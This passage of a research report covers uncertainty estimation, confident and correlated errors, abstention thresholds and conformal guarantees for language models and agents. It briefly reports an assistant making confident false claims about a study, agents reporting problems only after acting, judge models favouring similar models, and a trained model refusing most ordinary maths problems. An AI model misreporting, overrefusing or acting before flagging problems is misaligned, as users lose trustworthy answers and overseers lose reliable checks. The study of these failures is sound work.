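*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested three families of methods on five models and four sets of tasks that involve conversation and tools. Scores from token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. Among methods that need little compute, asking the model to assess its whole run worked best in most settings. Running the task several times and comparing the actions was often the best overall, but it requires a safe copy of the environment. Nobody could have checked the PocketOS agent this way on the live database, because any run could have deleted it. Self-assessment also has limits, since in tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer agents' stated confidence was not always better than older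 agents' at separating successes from failures.

### Missing knowledge or an unclear request?

None of the scores for a single model shows why the model is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a model is asked ten times how many phones a country has, its answers may split evenly because it doesn't know the figure, or because "phones" could mean mobiles or landlines. In the first case the model should search, and in the second it should ask the user.

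Hamidieh and colleagues present self-disagreement as the aleatoric part of uncertainty and the cross-model term as the epistemic part. This works in some cases but not in others, as their formulas show when applied to simple examples:

| Situation | Self-disagreement | Cross-model term | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always gives one year, and three of four others give different years | 0 | 0.75 | Look it up |
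| Every model reads "phones" as mobiles half the time and landlines half the time | 0.5 | 0 | Ask the user |
| No model knows a birthday, and each picks a date at random | About 1 | About 0 | Look it up |

In the last row, the uncertainty comes entirely from missing knowledge, but the formula classes it as aleatoric. The cross-model term detects missing knowledge only when each model answers consistently but different models give different answers.

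A more direct test applies the earlier formula for reducible uncertainty by searching for the missing information and measuring the entropy again. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 before a search and 9 and 1 afterwards, the entropy has dropped from 1.03 to 0.33 nats, so most of the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. If the answers are still split between mobiles and landlines, more searching is unlikely to help, but the split suggests what clarifying question to ask. The test requires a second round of sampling and a search that may be unnecessary.

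This test starts only if the model shows some doubt. If the grid agent doesn't know about the engineer's unrecorded warning and chooses to raise the load in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, so the test does not start.

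## Which failures come without any sign of doubt?

Errors can come without any sign of doubt, like the grid agent's ten identical choices. Researchers called such errors *unknown unknowns* well before today's chatbots existed. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost challenged workers to find them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, contrast them with known unknowns, which are errors a model makes with low confidence.

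Lakkaraju and colleagues trace unknown unknowns mainly to a mismatch between the training data and the cases a model is used on. Suppose a program learns to identify edible mushrooms in a region where every white mushroom with a ring is edible. A poisonous white, ringed species from elsewhere would resemble the easiest cases in its training, so the program would call it edible with high confidence, and only information from outside the model could reveal the error.

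Language models can also be confidently wrong about familiar material. If a model learned a falsehood that many web pages repeat, it may state that falsehood every time. A model can even give a wrong answer confidently when it knows the right one.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the errors that repeated sampling can't reveal. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the wrong answer. They then tested how well several methods could separate right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on science questions.

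| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Word probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done better than chance on the repeated errors, because the researchers selected errors that didn't vary between samples. The probe doesn't depend on sampling, so it is more informative that the probe was also worse at telling these errors from right answers.

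Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. With invented numbers, a small model might make 40 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model 10 of each. The large model makes far fewer errors, but half of them give no warning, compared with a fifth of the small model's. This would help explain why newer agents in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues were not always better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The models Tan and colleagues tested date from 2024, so the newest ones may behave differently.

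### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reported that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they know the right one. A larger follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), measured how often this happens. The researchers asked open models each trivia question six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were right. When they changed the prompt, such as by adding an instruction to be accurate, the models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama 3.1, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

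To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with right answers. This shift can't add a missing fact, so it should help mainly where the fact is present. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had always failed.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and which of three estimators the researchers used. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Instruction tuning seemed to make errors more certain. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of 0.9 or more.

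In these cases the model has the fact, so they are not strictly knowledge-gap failures, but the user receives the same confident wrong answer. Rephrasing the question may expose some of them, but the errors made with certainty were also the most likely to recur when the researchers changed the prompt.

### What share of errors looks confident?

The share varies with the model, the task and the estimator. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was wrong on 52% of all results, so the share of its errors that looked confident was:

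0.77 × 0.48 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 71%

The same calculation gives about 47% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement came from their position, since a model that favours option B, for example, will keep choosing it whatever the question is.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested six leading newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 41 finance questions whose evidence lay among irrelevant documents. Under the original automatic grading, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 9% with less than 50. That grading had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and under a provisional correction the 72% falls to about 50%. None of the agents declined to answer, but the required format asked for an answer and the scoring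 gave no credit for abstaining.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that the choice of estimator affects which wrong answers receive very high confidence. One estimator gave very high confidence to many wrong answers in competition mathematics, while another did so on legal questions. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators on four benchmarks in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* and found that their association with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The best probe from Obeso and colleagues still missed about 30% of invented items at a 10% false-alarm rate.

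These figures suggest that even a fairly good uncertainty estimate fails to flag roughly 30% to 50% of errors as doubtful. People who reviewed every flagged case would still not see 3,000 to 5,000 of every 10,000 errors.

Overconfident estimates can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 9 of 87. It solved 3 of the 8 problems it gave an 80% to 89% chance, and only 2 of the 42 it gave a 50% to 59% chance. The AUROC was 0.71, so ranking the proofs by estimate would help someone decide which to read first. But a rule that accepted everything above 80% would have been wrong six times out of nine.

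### Detectors on unfamiliar material

A trained hallucination detector can perform much worse when the subject changes. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations in general text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations it flags, was 0.915 on general text but 0.52 on biomedical claims. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 on a test where half the claims are false.

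The probes in Tan and colleagues' study lost less performance on a new subject. On the repeated errors in science questions, the Llama probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when the researchers trained it on trivia instead of science. The probe therefore still did worst on errors that were both confident and from a new subject.

Retraining on the new subject can repair a detector, as Chundru and Biswas recommend, but it requires examples already marked as right or wrong. A hospital could collect these for common conditions but would have few for a disease its doctors have never seen. Thresholds set by testing past cases have the same problem, even when the method is designed to cap the error rate, because they all rely on future cases resembling the tested ones.

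### When a second model makes the same mistake

Another way to catch a confident error is to have a second model check the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If they have identical blind spots, both miss the same 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let r be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical:

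share that both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the average correlation between the six companies' agents was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the corrected grading. Checkers with those correlations would together miss 4.9% and 2.9% of errors, respectively, which is three to five times as many as independent checkers would miss. This is only an illustration, because the agents were answering questions rather than checking answers.

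Larger studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the second (13% by chance). More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

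Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

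The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B as right 67% of the time, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

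Newer studies also find that models' errors are correlated, though some overstate the effect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the figure for people comes from earlier research on other questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, after reducing the influence of extreme values. An audit in the same study found that faulty answer keys, which can make models appear to share errors, were not the main cause of the correlation.

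Voting also helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Of the 9.5% of questions that the best model got wrong, another model got most right (at least 7.9% of all questions). Flagging the questions on which models disagreed could therefore have caught most of the best model's errors, but it would also have flagged every question that the best model got right and a weaker model got wrong.

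### How much independence remains

Two models that agree when both are wrong may still seldom be wrong on the same question. A second model repeats the first one's error with this probability:

chance of a repeated error = chance that the second is also wrong × chance that they then give the same answer

If the second model also fails on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the errors and contradicts the rest. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap for errors that a model makes every time. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

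Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each problem separately. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 hard competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the questions in a broad knowledge test. When all four agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on a larger set of mathematics problems but only 77% of the time on GPQA. Some of the shared GPQA errors came from a convention that every model applied, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

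Liu also found that a model scoring its own candidate answers did barely better than a majority vote of its samples. This suggests that a second model should solve the problem itself rather than be asked to approve the first model's answer.

Even then, the second model may help least when the first one is most confident. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap judge settled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to another judge. On most sets of cases, the cheap judge's errors were concentrated in its less confident verdicts, as the design requires. But errors that the other judge would also have made were most common in the cheap judge's top confidence band, so passing on those cases too would have corrected few of the errors there.

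### Checks that do not depend on confidence

Better models and tools remove many confident errors. A web search can correct an outdated fact, a test can expose a faulty program and a proof checker can reject an invalid step, however sure the model was. In Liu's experiment with code, when all the models' programs behaved identically, they passed 95% of held-out tests, against 53% when they differed. Running the tests would also catch the failures in the remaining 5%, which the models' agreement would miss.

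Such a check has to run every time, because an agent that searches only when it is uncertain won't look up a fact it is confidently wrong about. A check also covers only what somebody has specified, so a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing in a situation they don't cover.

While preparing *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, its author used Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but it also made three false claims about the study's design in the same confident tone. The author noticed inconsistencies and found the errors by reading the source documents. Someone without those documents, or without knowledge of the study, would probably have accepted the claims.

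No comparable check exists for unrecorded facts, such as the engineer's warning, or for facts that will become known only later. Nobody can test a forecast before the event, and a doctor may learn that a diagnosis was wrong only when the treatment fails. Two models that agree in such a case may both lack the same information.

People can still look for patterns in past errors and warn users about them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for groups in which a model failed at least a third of the time. They found five such groups for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 38% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one, which accounted for 11%, so a warning about it would not cover most of that model's errors.

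## When should a model abstain, and can its error rate be guaranteed?

When an error does come with some sign of doubt, a system needs a rule for how much doubt should make it abstain. The right rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a developer has enough past cases marked right or wrong, they can also set the cut-off for doubt so that the error rate among the answers given stays below a limit. This works only if future cases resemble the past ones.

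### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

average score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is above zero only if p is above 0.9. Answering gains 0.5 points on average when the chance of being right is 95%, and loses 1 point when it is 80%. For any other t, answering likewise gains points on average only when p exceeds t.

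Other scoring scales lead to the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and takes away t for a wrong one, so the average score for answering is p − t. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.

This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow developed in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. In the version given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of c, and the machine should abstain when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. In the game above, a wrong answer leaves the player 10 points worse off than a right one and abstaining leaves them 1 point worse off, so c is 0.1 and the threshold is again 0.9. If abstaining is almost as bad as an error, as when an agent steering a car at a wall stops responding, c is close to 1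 and the machine should nearly always act.

The rule doesn't require an exact probability, only one on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, a machine makes the same decision whether the probability is 88% or 96%. However, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence in one test but was right 82% of the time. A model like that would answer everything at t = 0.9 and lose about 0.8 points per question.

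### Telling the model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state both the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering. Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have long stated such penalties. Kalai and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The 2025 version of their paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

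The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct penalties of 1, 3 and 9 and calls such tests "open rubrics". It also shows that instructions can change which model gets more answers right. On 4,326 short factual questions without a stated rule, OpenAI's o4-mini got more right than the more cautious GPT-5-mini (20.6% against 16.0%), but it also got far more wrong (76.8% against 20.8%). When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got slightly more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

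The researchers then gave four leading models the same questions with stated penalties. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining. These models are about a year old. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience would give a positive score even at a penalty of 9, though that test used different questions and didn't state that penalty.

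A model that abstains more when told about a penalty isn't necessarily applying the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Instructing them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, one model treated up to 40% of the questions inconsistently, for instance by declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one. Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04.

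Wording also had a large effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which told models to answer multiple-choice questions only above a stated confidence. With the first wording, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 wordings the researchers then tried, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and adding an instruction to use their own confidence made almost no difference.

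Developers can train models to follow the threshold, but this has proved difficult. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, an earlier attempt to train one model on targets from the whole range failed. The developers of that attempt blamed the noise from mixing so many targets, while another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to learn every penalty at once. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four thresholds. It answered less as the threshold rose, but it often didn't follow the rule it was trained on.

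A simpler option is to have a separate program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. The program compares a confidence score with a threshold and withholds the answer if the score is too low, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers.

### The error rate against the answered share

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and a program ranks the answers from most to least confident. The answers ranked fourth, eighth and ninth are wrong. The table shows what happens if the program lets through all ten, the top seven or the top three.

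| Answers let through | Answered share | Error rate among them | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 30% | 7 | 4 | −20 |
| Top seven | 70% | 14% | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| Top three | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate at every possible cut-off against coverage, the share of questions answered. The best point on the curve depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model should answer everything. With a penalty of 1 it should answer only the top seven questions, and with a penalty of 9 only the top three.

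The curve's shape depends only on the ranking, so it reflects discrimination, not calibration. A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, so the program could give seven answers with no errors. A random ranking would leave the error rate at about 30% however many answers the program withheld. In the example, the fourth answer is a confident error, and withholding it also means withholding three right answers ranked below it. The curve is also jagged because there are so few answers, and the error rate for the top four, 25%, is higher than the rate for the top seven.

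*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) plots such curves for programs that recognise objects in photographs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, one program could answer 91% of cases with an error rate of about 25%. Cutting the error rate to 20% reduced the share answered to 82%, and cutting it from 5% to 2% reduced the share from 43% to 23%. The first refusals remove many errors, but later ones mostly remove right answers. Chow described these diminishing returns in 1970, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains.

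### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The error rate that a developer measures above a threshold may be low by luck. In the example, the top three answers were all right, but a model that is wrong 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting three in a row right (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). So the developer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 63%. If n answers contain no errors, the upper limit b is the solution of:

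(1 − b)^n = 0.05

With 100 error-free answers, the limit is about 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 error-free answers, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If some answers are wrong, a similar formula gives the limit, and the developer needs more cases for the same limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use this limit to choose the threshold:

1. Run the model on labelled cases that it didn't see in training, and rank the answers by confidence.
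2. Pick a threshold, count the errors among the answers above it, and calculate the upper limit on the true error rate.
3. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more cases. If not, try a higher one.

Each additional threshold the developer tests raises the chance that one passes by luck. The procedure therefore tries few thresholds, halving the range of candidates at each step (about 15 attempts for 25,000 cases), and makes each test stricter to compensate.

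On ImageNet the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% probability, while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. When the researchers checked the threshold on about 25,000 other pictures, the error rate was 1.9%.

The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, because the labelled cases show how often answers above each threshold are wrong. A poor score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the system answer fewer questions or none.

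### Conformal prediction and a robot that asks for help

*Conformal prediction* gives a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of just one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The set is larger when the case is more doubtful.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled multiple-choice questions. In each, the model divided its confidence among the options, and the right option received:

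0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

For an 80% guarantee, the developer takes the eighth highest value, 0.30, as the cut-off. On a new question, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the confidence of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten values. The first eight places are at or above the cut-off, so the set has an 8/10 probability of containing the right option. In general, with N labelled cases and a permitted failure rate ε, the cut-off is the value at place (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the highest.

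Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person. In their example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible next actions, add a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and give each option a probability. Conformal prediction then selects which options to keep. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose among them. With the cut-off of 0.30 above, the robot would ask if the probabilities were 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but not if they were 0.80 and 0.15.

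In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore scores the whole sequence by the lowest confidence given to a correct action at any step, so that its guarantee covers the entire task.

In one experiment a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, of which it knew only some. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with at least one question |
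|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method that adds up confidences | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly and asked for help less often than the simpler method, but it still needed a person in nearly every trial. The guarantee covers only the share of tasks that succeed, and a system can reach a high share by always asking for help. When the researchers replaced the language model in a kitchen task with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain option letters whatever they stood for, the system still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

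The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text description of the scene is complete and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Today's models would probably need to ask less often than the 2023 models, but the guarantee would still depend on these assumptions.

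### Guarantees for language models

Conformal prediction is harder to apply to free text, because a right answer can be worded in many ways and there is no fixed list of options. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes several adaptations. One removes claims from a text until the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability. Another decides only whether to answer or abstain.

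Such methods limit different things, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains. Some limit the chance, across all questions, that the model gives a wrong answer. Others limit the error rate among the questions it answers, which is the figure someone reading an answer needs. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 5 of them wrong, the first figure is 5% and the second is 50%.

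*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) limits the second figure with a method close to that of Geifman and El-Yaniv. Dong and Shinnou ranked answers by semantic entropy and tested seven older open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows some results on trivia questions.

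| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Answered share, target 10% | Answered share, target 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 52% | 24% (no threshold in 34 of 100 attempts) |
| Vicuna-7B | 17% | 57% | No threshold in 99 of 100 attempts |

Llama 3.1 made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B but could answer more questions at the 5% error target, presumably because semantic entropy ranked its answers better. Confident errors can make a target impossible to meet. For Vicuna-7B, even the most confident answers were usually not reliable enough to certify at 5%.

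Even a perfect ranking has to withhold some answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a proof that if a model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, the share of questions it must decline is at least:

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

Llama 3.1 got 27% of a set of common-sense questions wrong. To lower its error rate to 10% on the questions it answered, it would have had to decline at least 19% of the set. With semantic entropy used to choose which questions to decline, it declined 39%. About half of those refusals were needed only because semantic entropy ranked the questions imperfectly by how likely the model was to get them wrong.

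The results also show how someone could misuse a guarantee. On the common-sense questions, Vicuna-13B qualified for the 5% target in 14 of the 100 attempts, and in those its error rate averaged 5.5%. The attempts that passed were more likely to be ones where the calibration half happened to make the model look more accurate than it was. A company that kept drawing new test samples until one passed would end up with a threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover.

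A guarantee also depends on how the answers are graded. Dong and Shinnou counted a trivia answer as right if its wording had a similarity score of at least 0.6 with the reference answer. A wrong answer that differs from the reference only in a date could pass this test, so the true error rate might be higher than the certified one.

### When future cases differ from the test cases

All these guarantees assume that the labelled cases and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that, before looking at them, nobody would have reason to expect a given case in one group rather than the other. Random samples from the same stream of questions satisfy this, but exam questions and next year's customer requests probably don't.

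A change in the mix of cases can break the guarantee, even if the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose that, among the answers above the threshold, 2% are wrong on common topics and 20% on rare ones. If 5% of these answers in the test concern rare topics, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If people then use the system more for rare topics, and the share of these answers that concern them rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 7.4%.

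The problem appears with real questions in Moon's experiment, where a threshold set on one collection of trivia questions and applied to another scored worse, at t = 0.75, than telling the models to answer or say "I abstain". *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out cases, but states that it offers no guarantee if the cases change.

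The model and the way it samples answers must also stay the same for Dong and Shinnou's proof to hold, so a company that updates its model has to set the threshold again. The labelling this requires needn't take long for simple tasks. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 multi-step examples in about four hours. But if an expert needed an hour to judge each case, the same number of labels would take 400 hours, and some cases can't be labelled until much later, when the outcome is known.

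### An average can hide the worst cases

Even if the cases don't change, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all of them. Suppose a system with a guaranteed error rate of 10% answers 1,000 questions, 900 on common topics and 100 on rare ones. It could get 18 of the common ones wrong (2%) and 82 of the rare ones (82%). That makes 100 errors, so the system meets its target even though it gets most questions about rare topics wrong.

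A basic conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled samples the developer might have drawn. With nine labelled cases and an 80% target, the true success rate for a particular sample typically differs from the average by about 12 percentage points, and with 400 cases by about 2. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so that the target holds for 99% of the samples they could have drawn.

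A developer can reduce the first problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of case. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work by Fumera and colleagues that used a separate threshold for each class, because Chow's single threshold did badly when the probability estimates were wrong. But each kind of case then needs its own labelled cases. With a target of 1%, that means at least 299 answers for each kind, and more if any are wrong, so a system with 50 kinds would need at least 14,950.

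The developer must also be able to tell the kinds apart before the model answers. A hospital can set one threshold for children and another for adults because it knows each patient's age. The grid agent can't sort its requests to raise the load by whether an engineer has given a warning that wasn't recorded. If such warnings are rare, the agent could fail every time there is one and still meet its target.

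## Have models and agents learned to stop and ask?

Developers can use a separate program to withhold a model's doubtful answers, or train the model to decline to answer. On factual questions, this training can remove more than half of the wrong answers while losing a small share of the right ones. Agents are further behind. In tests from July 2026, researchers gave agents pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should stop. The best agents got both right in fewer than 60% of pairs, and some reported the problem only after they had acted.

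### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning teaches a model by example. Developers ask the model each training question many times. If it never answers correctly, they replace the reference answer with "I don't know" and train the model on the result. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. Its reinforcement learning gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

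The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If four of eight answers are wrong and four are "I don't know", the average is −0.5, so abstaining becomes more likely. If six are right and two are "I don't know", the average is 0.75, so abstaining becomes less likely. If abstaining also scored −1, training would not favour "I don't know" over a wrong guess.

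The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of factual questions without web search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Reward that treats abstaining as an error | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 (TruthRL) | 31% | 21% | 49% |

Compared with the original model, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53% to 21% and barely reduced the right ones. The third row is a better baseline for judging how many right answers were lost, because it shows how many questions the model could get right if it always answered. Compared with that row, the model that learned to decline gave about 6 fewer right answers per 100 questions, some of which would have been lucky guesses, and about 43 fewer wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, there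 were 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones.

Teaching by example can make a model decline far too often. The researchers trained the models only on factual questions but also tested them on school mathematics. Llama solved 83% of the problems before training. After R-Tuning, which teaches by example, it declined 91% of them and solved 2%, while after TruthRL it solved 85%.

Under Chow's rule, a model that earns r points for abstaining should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies:

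p > (1 + r) ÷ 2

Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on one question set, this time giving the model search results.

| Points for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

Raising the points from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising them again removed only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with 6 right ones.

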